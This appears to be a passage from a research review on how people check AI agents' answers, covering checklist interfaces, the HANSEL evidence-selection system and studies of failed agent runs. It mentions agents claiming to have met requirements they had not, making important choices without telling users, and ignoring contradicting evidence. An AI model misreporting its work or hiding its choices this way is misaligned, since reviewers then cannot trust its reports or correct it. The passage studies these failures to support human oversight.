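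People's explanations also suggest that the flowchart encouraged gist-based judgment. Many who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry one out incorrectly, and an outline of the steps won't reveal the error.

For the last study, the researchers linked an improved checklist to the full record of the agent's work. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary record. They were right 77% of the time with the checklist and 73% without it, a difference of only two judgments out of 48. They found errors faster with the checklist, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

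The green ticks on the checklist may be the reason. The researchers ticked a requirement if the agent claimed to have met it, whether or not it had. Participants could click through to the evidence, but some still confidently accepted a wrong answer. Raters in the fact-checking experiments also over-relied on verdicts, even when the quotations were on the same screen.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, focus on the evidence instead. They examined 96 web-agent tasks and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average task mattered for checking the answer. Their system picks out the relevant web pages and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. A user checking an agent's answer about the cheapest flat in Detroit could see at once that it had searched the wrong city, and correct the search on the same page.

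In a study with 14 people, the system reduced the time and effort people needed on tasks they completed correctly. But it missed about 14% of the pages that mattered, and a reviewer who looks only at the selected pages might not realise that one is missing.

An assistant could be especially useful if it looked for evidence against the agent's conclusions. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. So in about 63% of failed runs, an assistant could have shown a reviewer a specific contradiction that the agents had ignored. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for the related skill of finding important choices that an agent made without telling the user and locating the evidence for them.

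Even the full record may not settle whether an agent genuinely verified its work. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), people who read agents' logs agreed only modestly on this question (kappa 0.29). An assistant that displays "Result verified" would therefore present a disputed judgment as fact. If it instead displayed the command the agent ran and its output, the reviewer could decide whether the check tested anything.
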